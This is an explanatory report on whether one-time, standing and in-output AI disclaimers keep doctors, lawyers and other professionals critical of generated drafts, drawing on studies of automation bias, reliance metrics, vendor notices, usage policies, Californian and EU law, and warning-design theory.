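# Do one-time and out-of-text AI disclaimers keep professionals critical of generated content?

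## Kinds of AI disclaimer and the ways their effect is measured

An AI disclaimer is a statement that an AI system's output may be wrong, or that the user should check it. Companies attach disclaimers to chatbots and writing assistants because large language models, the software that generates the text, can state false claims as fluently as true ones. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) add that a disclaimer may limit an organisation's liability.

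Doctors, lawyers, analysts and other professionals now use generative AI for first drafts of letters, briefs and reports. Whoever signs the text is the main check on it. Epic (2025), whose electronic health record includes such a drafting tool, states in a feature sheet that clinicians review generated documentation before sending it. The disclaimer is meant to keep this review from becoming a formality.

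In a hypothetical case, a patient messages her doctor to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A language model has already drafted a reply that says yes and gives a dose. Her kidney disease makes ibuprofen risky, but it is recorded only in a two-year-old note that the model never received. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied a real system of this kind, following 162 clinicians at Stanford Health Care for five weeks in 2023. Epic's software sent incoming messages, a few items of patient data and the latest clinic note to OpenAI's GPT-4, then showed clinicians the draft and let them start with it or with a blank reply. In one experiment, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, most physicians did not correct the errors in such drafts.

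The hospital could warn this doctor on screen when she first logs in, in a line under the message window, or inside the draft. These are different interventions, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

### Frequency, place and content

A one-time notice appears at sign-up, at first use or in training. Stanford introduced its drafting tool through email and short presentations at group meetings, and a hospital can use such occasions to give a one-time notice. Other systems repeat the warning at the start of each session, with each output, or when the user sends the text.

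Research on privacy offers a finer scale. *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* (Schaub, Balebako and colleagues, 2015) classified the notices that tell people how software handles their data. Schaub (2019) lists six timings from that work: at setup, just in time, context-dependent, periodic, persistent and on demand. These apply fairly easily to AI disclaimers. A context-dependent warning, for example, would appear to the doctor only when a draft mentions a drug. The scheme also separates blocking notices, which users must respond to before continuing, from non-blocking ones. A box that the doctor must close before sending a reply has the same timing as a grey line beside the send button, but only the box interrupts her.

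Disclaimers differ in how far they are from the possible error. The terms of use are furthest away, in a separate document. A standing notice stays on the screen but outside the generated text, for example under the input box. An in-output disclaimer is part of each generated text or attached to it, at the beginning or end or, closest of all, at the doubtful sentence itself. Designers do change where these notices appear. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) contrasts the column of limitations in the ChatGPT of 2022 with much smaller notices at the edge of later screens such as Grok's. Placement also affects whether a disclaimer stays with copied text. A lawyer who pastes an AI draft into a word processor leaves the standing notice behind, while an in-output disclaimer stays in the draft until someone deletes it.

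The frequency of a disclaimer and its place need to be considered separately. A standing notice is as frequent as a disclaimer can be, if frequency is measured by hours on the screen, but it is outside the text the doctor is reading, and how often she looks at it is unknown. Suppose a hospital replaces its login notice with a line at the top of every draft and finds that doctors catch more errors. It can't tell whether frequency or place helped, because it changed both at once. A cleaner test would add a third group that sees the login notice again every morning, so that only the frequency differs from the original.

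The problem affects how widely published results apply. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 American crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In one condition, the researchers added the same reminder to verify the information to every piece of AI advice, imitating the disclaimers on real chatbots. The fixed wording resembles a chatbot's standing notice, but the reminder appeared inside the advice, so any effect it had may not hold for a disclaimer in the margin.

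The third property is content. An AI label only identifies a text as AI-generated. A general disclaimer adds that AI output may be wrong, in the same words for every output. A specific warning identifies what is likely to be wrong, which can be a type of content, such as drug doses, or a particular item, such as one dose in the text.

Labels and disclaimers may have different readers, although people often discuss them as if they were the same thing. UC San Diego Health uses a line in its AI-drafted replies to tell patients that part of the message was generated automatically and that a named physician reviewed and edited it (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*). Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, want professional organisations to help write national guidelines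 for such disclosure. The line may be good for candour towards patients, but it does not warn the physician, who has still to carry out the review it describes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Critics bristle over creating MyChart messages with AI*, most health systems leave the label off because they fear that it would look like an excuse for sending messages without proper vetting.

One message window could hold all of the following invented notices at once.

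| Notice | Frequency | Place | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen to accept at first login | Once | Apart from the work | General disclaimer |
| Line under the message window | Always visible | Screen margin | General disclaimer |
| First line of the draft | Each output | In the text | General disclaimer |
| Last line of the reply to the patient | Each output | In the text | AI label |
| Box after a click on "send" | Each sending | Over the draft | General disclaimer |
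| Mark beside the ibuprofen dose | Only when a draft contains a dose | At the doubtful sentence | Specific warning |

### Automation bias and reliance

All these notices address automation bias, a term older than chatbots for the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, either by accepting wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The doctor accepts wrong advice if she leaves the ibuprofen dose in the reply. If the patient also mentioned black stools, a possible sign of bleeding, and the draft omits this, she may overlook it too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports both patterns from small or non-randomised studies of doctors, in which those reading medical images became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong and also when the AI missed a cancer. Omissions are hard to cover with a disclaimer that marks doubtful sentences,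 because there is no sentence to mark.

Over-reliance is a particular instance of using AI output when it is wrong, whereas automation bias is a tendency. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance refers to behaviour, not a feeling or attitude. They distinguish it from trust because people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a doctor with forty messages left to answer may send an AI-drafted reply despite distrusting it.

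The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting AI output that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A warning therefore can't be judged only by how much it reduces over-reliance, since a notice that frightened doctors into discarding every draft would eliminate over-reliance but make the tool useless. The rate at which people use the output isn't enough to measure appropriate reliance either. On average, the Stanford clinicians started from the draft in 20 per cent of the replies for which they had one, which could mean that they selected drafts sensibly or that they left many useful ones unused.

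Appropriate reliance is also judged by results, so it can come about by luck. A doctor who sends every draft unread has relied on them perfectly if they all happen to be correct. Sánchez describes a better habit, calibrated reliance, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the system's output as one piece of evidence and verify any disagreement. He presents this as one end of a continuum, not as an observed type of clinician.

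### Scepticism, verification and reliance

Researchers therefore can't tell from what a professional sent alone whether she stayed critical. Blanchard and colleagues divide the process into scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source. This can fail if, for example, the doctor opens the patient's record and reads the latest note but misses the older one that mentions the kidney disease. Reliance is how the response affects the professional's decision.

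Scepticism does not guarantee verification, and neither guarantees a change in reliance. A doctor can doubt an AI draft and still use it, or discard it without having found an error. A disclaimer acts most directly on scepticism, but researchers have mostly measured reliance. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify, two examine scepticism, six examine verification, and the remaining ten examine reliance alone. When a disclaimer fails to change reliance in one of those ten, readers cannot tell whether people ignored the warning, took it in but did not check, or checked and found nothing.

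Questionnaires can be a poor way to measure a disclaimer's effect, as one small example shows. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a school student's exploratory survey of 52 mostly highly educated respondents, compared short texts with no disclaimer, a plain or bold disclaimer at the end, or a banner at the top. Respondents rated their trust in the text and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The average influence rating was 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer and 3.23 to 3.40 for the others. Because the rating was nearly as high without a disclaimer, it can hardly have measured a disclaimer's effect. Neither rating records whether anyone checked a fact.

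### Formulas for reliance

Behavioural experiments usually ask for an answer before the AI's advice appears and for another one afterwards. Where the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

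If an analyst estimates that a repair will cost 100,000 dollars, sees an AI estimate of 160,000 and settles on 130,000, she has moved 30,000 of a possible 60,000, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean that she kept her own figure, and 1 that she adopted the AI's. The measure becomes unstable when the first answer is close to the advice, because the difference between them is the denominator. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, one crowdworker went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. The researchers dropped weights with a magnitude above 5.

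The weight of advice shows how far someone moved and leaves open whether the move was wise. If the repair costs 170,000, the analyst moved too little, and if it costs 90,000 she should have stayed where she was. For this reason Bo and colleagues also compute an appropriate reliance ratio, which compares behaviour towards good and bad advice:

$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{good advice followed} \,/\, \text{all good advice}}{\text{bad advice followed} \,/\, \text{all bad advice}}$$

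The ratio leaves out cases in which the person's first answer already agreed with the advice, because agreement doesn't show reliance. A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice at the same rate, as they would if they couldn't tell the two apart. A ratio above 1 means they follow good advice more readily, and a ratio below 1 means they follow bad advice more readily, which is worse than chance.

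The ratio can hide how many good suggestions a reviewer rejects and exaggerate differences in overall accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that two reviewers each receive ten good and ten bad suggestions. Reviewer A follows 8 of the good ones and 6 of the bad ones, so her ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or 1.33. Reviewer B follows 6 good and 3 bad, so B's ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2.0. B's ratio is clearly better, although B rejected four good suggestions to A's two and made 13 right decisions out of 20, only one more than A.

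B's lead disappears when the tool is more accurate. If 90 of 100 suggestions are good and the reviewers' habits stay the same, A makes 76 right decisions (72 good suggestions followed and 4 bad ones rejected) and B makes 61, though their ratios are unchanged. A accepts 6 errors and rejects 18 good suggestions, while B accepts 3 and rejects 36. B's caution is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than six times the harm of rejecting a good suggestion, which is plausible for a drug dose and doubtful for a clumsy phrase. The ratio also ignores how often reviewers follow the tool. A reviewer who followed 20% of the good suggestions and 10% of the bad ones would also score 2.0, having hardly used it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that other researchers add the two rates of correct behaviour together or report them side by side. Reporting them side by side seems safest, because readers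 can then judge for themselves how much each kind of mistake matters.

Experiments that ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice probably understate how much professionals over-rely on drafts they see from the start. Bo and colleagues chose this design because crowdworkers have little stake in the task, and showing them the advice at once can produce artificially high over-reliance. But a doctor with a draft on her screen has usually not written her own reply first. Requiring an initial answer is already a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can accept AI output, so these experiments test disclaimers on people who have just done some independent thinking.

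Acceptance is also harder to measure for long texts. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a generated text can be partly right and its reader may keep one sentence and reject the next, so there is no single act of acceptance to count. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies of replies to patients often resort to message length or edit distance, the amount of change between the draft and the final version. Edit distance is a poor measure of criticism, because a doctor who rewrites the greeting but leaves the ibuprofen dose unchanged scores higher than one who only deletes the dose.

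Researchers can get closer by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many survive the review. This measures over-reliance directly, but it doesn't show whether a doctor who missed an error never doubted the draft or looked for errors and found none. Blanchard and colleagues suggest recording behaviour, such as which sources a user consults. In the ibuprofen case, the useful record would be whether the doctor opened the note from two years ago.

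## Where AI products and the law place disclaimers

The large chatbots keep a short standing notice on the screen, outside the answer. ChatGPT began with something closer to a one-time notice. *ChatGPT Disclaimers*, a set of screenshots from the early product, includes a box with a "Next" button that described the service as a free research preview and warned that it might "occasionally generate incorrect or misleading information". By May 2023 every page of the interface also carried the warning "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted this warning after a lawyer filed invented cases with a court. He called it clearly inadequate because ChatGPT also generates arguments and new details to support its inventions. OpenAI later shortened the warning to "ChatGPT can make mistakes.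 Check important info."

Its competitors use almost the same words. BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes a persistent footnote, "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." *Claude's three most common prompts*, a guide on the software directory ToolNavs, quotes a similar line from Anthropic's chatbot, "Claude can make mistakes. Please double-check responses". These disclaimers are general, with the same wording whether the chatbot is writing a poem or giving a drug dose.

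The companies give more demanding advice on their help pages. In *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* recommends using ChatGPT for a first draft and always verifying quotes and data. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* asks users to scrutinise high-stakes advice and to open the web pages that Claude cites, since they may contain context that its summary lacks. These products therefore place their more useful warnings further from the generated text. A lawyer who reads only the on-screen line learns that she should check the output, but not that quotations need particular care.

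Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, so many professionals encounter it at work. Microsoft added the sentence "AI-generated content may be incorrect" at the bottom of each chat in an update that also removed duplicate notices to simplify the screen. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft told administrators that some users found the disclaimer too distracting and others too subtle, and that it would turn the disclaimer off by default. By December, Microsoft (2025) had dropped this plan for Copilot Chat. The disclaimer would stay visible, and an organisation could put it in bold and link it to its own AI policy.

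*Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat*, systems engineer Asböck's account of the new setting, reports that the setting's description still reflected the abandoned plan, under which users would see no disclaimer unless an administrator enabled the setting. Asböck left it disabled for several days, and the ordinary disclaimer still appeared. Employers can therefore make the notice more prominent but apparently can't remove it. A company could use bold in half its offices and compare how many errors each half missed, keeping the notice's place and frequency the same.

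### What happens when the text leaves the screen

None of these standing notices is copied along with text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, so a colleague who later reviews the pasted text doesn't see the warning. Microsoft's *New policy to add watermarks to content generated or altered* (2026) announces a setting that lets organisations watermark video and audio that AI has produced or changed. This watermark stays with the content, but the setting does not cover a memo drafted in Copilot.

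Professional software produces the draft closer to where it will be used, which makes it easier to overlook that the disclaimer is left behind. In Epic's health record, the doctor edits the generated reply and sends it from the same place. The patient receives only the message, without any warning that appeared beside the draft. The message carries a label only if the hospital adds one, as UC San Diego Health does. The research assistants in Lexis and Westlaw, the two main American legal databases, link to the authorities behind an answer. A link gives the lawyer a way to check the answer, not just a reminder to do so, but she still has to open it and read the case.

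Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, gives designers unusually exact instructions on where to place AI disclaimers. On the *Disclaimer* page of its design guide, it tells them to put the notice at the bottom of the card or region it describes, to avoid a global footer, and to omit the notice where there is no real limitation to report. The default text is as general as the chatbots' ("AI can make mistakes. Verify important information and double check responses."), so the notice is closer to the content but no more specific. Because the notice is a separate component, a claims adjuster who copies only the AI summary above it loses the warning.

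*Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, an entry in Microsoft's collection of examples for people who build AI products, presents Gemini's disclaimer as a technique that may reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them in context with the system's actual users. Gemini's disclaimer is a weak example of the guideline in the entry's title, because "can make mistakes" doesn't indicate how often Gemini is wrong, or about what.

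### What developers require of businesses that build on their models

Many professionals use AI only through a hospital's or law firm's software, not on a chatbot's own website. The software sends text to a model in the background, and the software's maker chooses the warning they see. The model's developer can influence that choice through its usage policy, the rules that customers accept.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets two conditions for what it calls high-risk recommendations, which include advice to an individual about a legal matter, a medical treatment or a personal investment. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it. The recipient must also be clearly told that AI helped produce it. This version of the policy takes effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API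 Usage Policy*, an entry in a service that tracks such documents.

If the hospital in the ibuprofen example had built its drafting tool on Claude, the reply would count as a high-risk recommendation because it advises a named patient on a drug and a dose. The doctor would have to review it, and the patient would have to be told that AI was involved. The policy makes the doctor responsible for the reply's accuracy, but it does not require anyone to warn her that the draft may be wrong, either once or with each message. It also excludes internal drafting, research and summaries unless they are themselves the advice delivered. The requirements therefore do not cover a junior lawyer who asks Claude to summarise case law for a partner, although the summary could include an invented case.

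Anthropic has changed when its policy requires disclosure and which uses the high-risk rules cover. ConductAtlas notes that the earlier rule for high-risk uses required businesses to disclose the use of AI at the start of a session. The new rule for high-risk advice does not specify when they must disclose it. For chatbots that serve the public, businesses may put a notice either at the start of each chat or in the interface, so Anthropic treats a repeated notice and a standing one as equivalent. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* had limited the high-risk requirements to output that consumers see, excluding dealings between businesses. The requirements now depend instead on whether the software gives a recommendation about an individual.

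OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November, require professional involvement for some uses but contain no general duty to show a disclaimer or an AI label. They prohibit tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, law and credit without human review. The policies do not define appropriate involvement, so a doctor who only glances at a draft before sending it might meet the requirement.

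Liability gives the companies another reason to word their terms this way. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the clause on licensed advice as one way AI developers shift liability to users. A warning in the terms of use may shift liability even if no doctor or lawyer reads it.

### Disclaimers that the models write themselves

A model can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 did this. The test used 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, along with 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, each paired with a patient's question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" The researchers submitted everything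 to each model three times between February and April 2025. They used the interface for software developers, so the standing notices on the companies' own websites were not part of the test.

Automated searches for typical phrases, combined with manual review, identified the disclaimers. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor was not enough.

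On the medical questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 12.4 per cent for models released in 2023, 7.5 per cent for those released in 2024 and 0.97 per cent for those released in 2025. All the testing took place in 2025. Each yearly average depends heavily on which models are in it, because developers differed widely. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2 per cent of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5 per cent.

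Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate for images fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their rates for individual models. Averaging those rates gives 20.0 per cent for the two 2023 models, close to the published figure, and about 10.4 per cent for the four 2025 models, ten times the published figure. The difference comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which still added disclaimers to 26.9 per cent of its answers on mammograms, 68.8 per cent on chest X-rays and 26.0 per cent on skin images. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none. By these averages, the disclaimer rate for images fell by about half, and most of the remaining disclaimers came from one company.

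Disclaimer rates also varied with the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3 per cent of those about the safety and interactions of medicines. Across all the models, questions about medicines had the lowest rate, 2.5 per cent. The ibuprofen question belongs to this category, and an error in the answer could do serious harm. The models matched warnings to risk somewhat better with images, including more disclaimers for mammograms with highly suspicious findings than for normal ones. Models that interpreted images more accurately included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Fewer warnings are defensible if errors become rarer, but the remaining errors are then less likely to carry a warning.

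Later studies suggest that models still urge caution. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. A rating model placed each of the 908 answers on a five-step scale, from no disclaimer, through a general statement about the model's limits, to an urgent instruction to seek medical help. The four models advised seeing a professional in some form in 97 per cent of the answers, and gave stronger advice when questions were more urgent. The ratings were imperfect, as the rating model's agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial.

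The 97 per cent reported by Reis and colleagues and the 0.97 per cent reported by Sharma and colleagues can both be right, because the studies counted different things. Reis and colleagues, in the later study, counted "You should make an appointment with your GP" as a referral, while Sharma and colleagues did not count it at all. Reis and colleagues also recorded only the strongest category in each answer, so their figures cannot show how many answers also stated the model's limits explicitly. A referral protects a patient who is alone with a chatbot, but it is of little use to a doctor reviewing a draft, because she is the professional it recommends consulting.

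Results vary between tests even when the definitions of a disclaimer are similar. On children's hip X-rays, *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found explicit disclaimers in 96.9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers. On mammograms, Sharma and colleagues had found them in 11.7 per cent of answers from the May 2024 version and in none from the November version. Newer models are no more consistent. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of advice on low back pain, models included health disclaimers in 82.8 per cent of 250 answers to written questions but in 28 per cent of 50 answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in no answer about an image.

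Prompt style is one cause of this variation, and it affects professionals directly. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* compared several prompt styles using questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. With the style labelled DL, apparently for "doctor-level", cautionary statements appeared in 1.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 6.7 per cent of Claude 3.5's and 20.0 per cent of Gemini 1.5's. With the style labelled PF, apparently for "parent-friendly", the figures were around 70 per cent. If those readings of the labels are right, models warn least often when they write for a clinician, and the audits, which mostly use patient-style questions, overstate how often doctors see a disclaimer in the output.

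Disclaimers also do not reliably identify dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional cases of acute eye problems and compared, for each case, the share of potentially harmful answers with the share that contained a disclaimer. For DeepSeek R1, the two shares had almost no linear correlation.

### Laws that fix the place or frequency of a notice

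Few laws specify where or how often an AI notice must appear, and those that do mostly protect the person who receives the AI output. The table compares the main Californian and European rules with Anthropic's contractual ones.

| Rule | Who is informed | Time or place of the notice | Effect of professional review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-risk advice | Recipient of the advice | Not fixed | Notice still required |
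| Anthropic, public chatbots | Chatbot user | Start of each chat, or in the interface | None |
| California AB 3030, letters and emails | Patient | Start of each message | Notice no longer required |
| California AB 3030, online chat | Patient | Throughout the chat | Notice no longer required |
| California SB 243, known minors | Child using a companion chatbot | At least every three hours | None |
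| EU AI Act, Article 50, chatbots | Chatbot user | By the first interaction | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50, published text on matters of public interest | Reader | By the first exposure | Notice no longer required if someone holds editorial responsibility |

Since January 2025, AB 3030 has applied to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. It does not cover messages about appointments and bills. The statute calls its notice a disclaimer, but the notice only has to say that generative AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human, so in this report's terms it is an AI label. The label must be prominent and at the top of the message, where the patient sees it before the advice.

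The exemption covers the situation that matters most here: if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message, nobody has to tell the patient about the AI. The doctor who sends the ibuprofen reply after reading it would be exempt, whether or not she noticed the error. This gives hospitals a reason to keep clinicians reviewing messages, which may be worth more to patients than a label. But the law sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, and it requires no notice to the clinician. Anthropic's policy is stricter about informing the recipient, since a customer must provide both the review and the disclosure.

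California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the clearest example of a law that sets how often a disclaimer must be repeated. It covers companion chatbots, which offer friend-like social interaction. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder does not have to mention accuracy. The law also excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations and productivity, so it would not cover a lawyer's drafting assistant.

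Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A notice at the first interaction is enough. A doctor who opens a feature called "AI draft" already knows she is using AI, and knowing this does not make the draft easier to check. Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark it in a form that machines can detect. Such a mark might survive copying better than a line on the screen, but software would detect it, not the professional reviewing the text. The duty to tell readers that published text on matters of public interest is AI-generated does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. AB 3030 has a similar exemption for reviewed text.

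Article 14 is the only provision here that concerns the reviewer's own judgement. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or override the output, and remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses explicitly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Even then, much professional drafting will fall outside these duties. A private law firm's writing assistant is not on the list, and a tool that only drafts messages to patients may not count as a medical device. Article 14 also prescribes no wording, place or frequency for warnings, so a provider could try to comply with a slide in a training course or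 with a mark beside each doubtful sentence.

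## What theory predicts about general, distant and repeated warnings

Research on warnings suggests that a training slide and a mark in the text will have different effects. Psychologists have studied warnings on medicines, chemicals and machines for decades. Much of their work fits the communication-human information processing model, which Michael Wogalter of North Carolina State University developed with colleagues. In this model, a source, such as a manufacturer, sends a warning through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in stages. Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010), in *Preface to the Special Issue*, list these stages as attention switch, attention maintenance, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour.

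In this model, the doctor with the ibuprofen draft must notice the disclaimer, read it, understand it, believe it, think it relevant to this reply, and then open the patient's record. A failure at any stage can stop the process. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) adapted the model to computer security and added two stages that matter here: retention (remembering the message when it is needed) and transfer (recognising a situation to which it applies). Cranor treats the stages as a checklist because people may skip or repeat some of them.

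A one-time notice is most likely to work at the start, since people are more likely to notice a warning the first time they use a product, according to *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002). It is more likely to fail later, at retention (remembering the warning) or transfer (applying it to a new case). A doctor who accepted a login notice in January has to remember it in June while answering a question about a sore knee. Transfer also depends on how closely the training examples resemble the later case, so a session about invented journal references may not help her suspect that a kidney diagnosis is missing.

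A standing notice relies less on the doctor's memory but is likely to fail to hold their attention. It does not interrupt the doctor, and Cranor warns that the more passive a message is, the more easily the user's main task or other items on the screen draw attention away from it. Habituation makes this worse, and later experiments on software warnings measured the effect. But repetition also helps people recall safety information, and Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can bring the hazard to mind even when it gets little conscious attention.

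Their review also concludes that warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space. In one study it cites, 98 per cent of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using. A login notice is far from the ibuprofen dose in both time and space, while a standing notice is near the dose in time but appears to the side of it.

Wording affects the later stages. On the same account, an effective warning includes a signal word such as "caution", a description of the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it and instructions for avoiding it. "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." describes the hazard vaguely, gives a vague instruction and omits the consequences. A more explicit notice for the hospital might be: "Caution: this draft does not use older notes. Check for kidney disease before confirming a dose, because some painkillers can damage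 the kidneys further."

These guidelines come mostly from research on physical hazards, and many of the studies behind them measured ratings instead of behaviour. The task is also different. A corrosive cleaner is always dangerous and gloves always protect against it, so a worker doesn't have to judge each bottle. Most AI drafts are harmless, and the reviewer has to find the ones that aren't.

### Why a constant disclaimer cannot identify the faulty draft

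Suppose the doctor reads the standing notice every time and believes it. She still can't use it to tell which draft is wrong, because it appears on sound and faulty drafts alike. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the point exact:

$$\text{odds of a fault after the notice} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{faulty draft})}{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{sound draft})}$$

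The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A notice that appears on every draft has a probability of 1 whether or not the draft is faulty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If 10 drafts in 100 are faulty, the probability that this one is faulty is 10 per cent both before and after she reads the notice.

For comparison, a hypothetical warning mark might appear on 6 of the 10 faulty drafts and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6. The probability of a fault would be 40 per cent in a marked draft (6 of 15) and just under 5 per cent in an unmarked one (4 of 85). The doctor could use the mark to decide where to look first, but she would miss four errors if she assumed that every unmarked draft was sound.

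But this calculation assumes that the doctor already knows how often the tool is wrong. If she thinks 1 draft in 100 is faulty and the true figure is 10 in 100, a disclaimer that corrects her should make her ten times as suspicious of every draft, which may be enough to start her checking. The usual wording, "can make mistakes", does this badly because it is equally true of a tool that errs in one answer in a thousand and a tool that errs in one in three. Once she has the right estimate, repeating the disclaimer gives her no new information and can only remind her of what she knows.

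A constant notice can also help if it contains something the reader can apply to individual drafts. The hospital's explicit notice would appear on every reply, but a doctor who knows that the tool lacks older notes can pick out the replies that depend on them. Blanchard and colleagues call this category-based scepticism, doubt based on knowing which kinds of content are error-prone or high-stakes, and contrast it with output-based scepticism, which starts from something odd in the answer itself. The likelihood-ratio argument therefore applies in full only to a disclaimer that is both constant and general.

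### Better discrimination or more suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, or simply by challenging more drafts. Signal detection theory separates these two changes, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each draft gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault and that she challenges the draft when the evidence exceeds her threshold. Her sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence from faulty drafts and from sound ones, in standard deviations. Her threshold, $c$, is higher when she demands more evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study language models, gives the usual formulas:

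$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of faulty drafts she challenges, $F$ is the share of sound drafts she challenges, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

In an illustrative case, a reviewer receives 100 drafts, 10 of them faulty. She catches 5 of the faulty drafts and wrongly challenges 9 of the 90 sound ones, so her sensitivity is 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.28, and her threshold is 0.64. A general disclaimer that makes her warier, but no better at spotting faults, might lower the threshold by 0.5. Both $z$ values would then rise by 0.5, and she would challenge 69 per cent of the faulty drafts and 22 per cent of the sound ones. A specific cue might instead raise her sensitivity to 2.0 without changing her rate of false alarms.

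| Illustrative case | Faulty drafts caught, of 10 | Sound drafts wrongly challenged, of 90 | Share of challenges that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| General warning, threshold lower by 0.5 | About 7 | About 20 | 26% |
| Specific cue, sensitivity of 2.0 | About 7.6 | 9 | 46% |

In this example, the general warning helps the doctor catch two more faulty drafts but also leads her to challenge about eleven more sound ones. That is worthwhile for drug doses, but she may drift back to her old threshold when her doubts so often turn out to be groundless. To catch 7.6 faulty drafts through wariness alone, she would have to challenge about 26 sound ones.

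The starting rates are plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct outputs.

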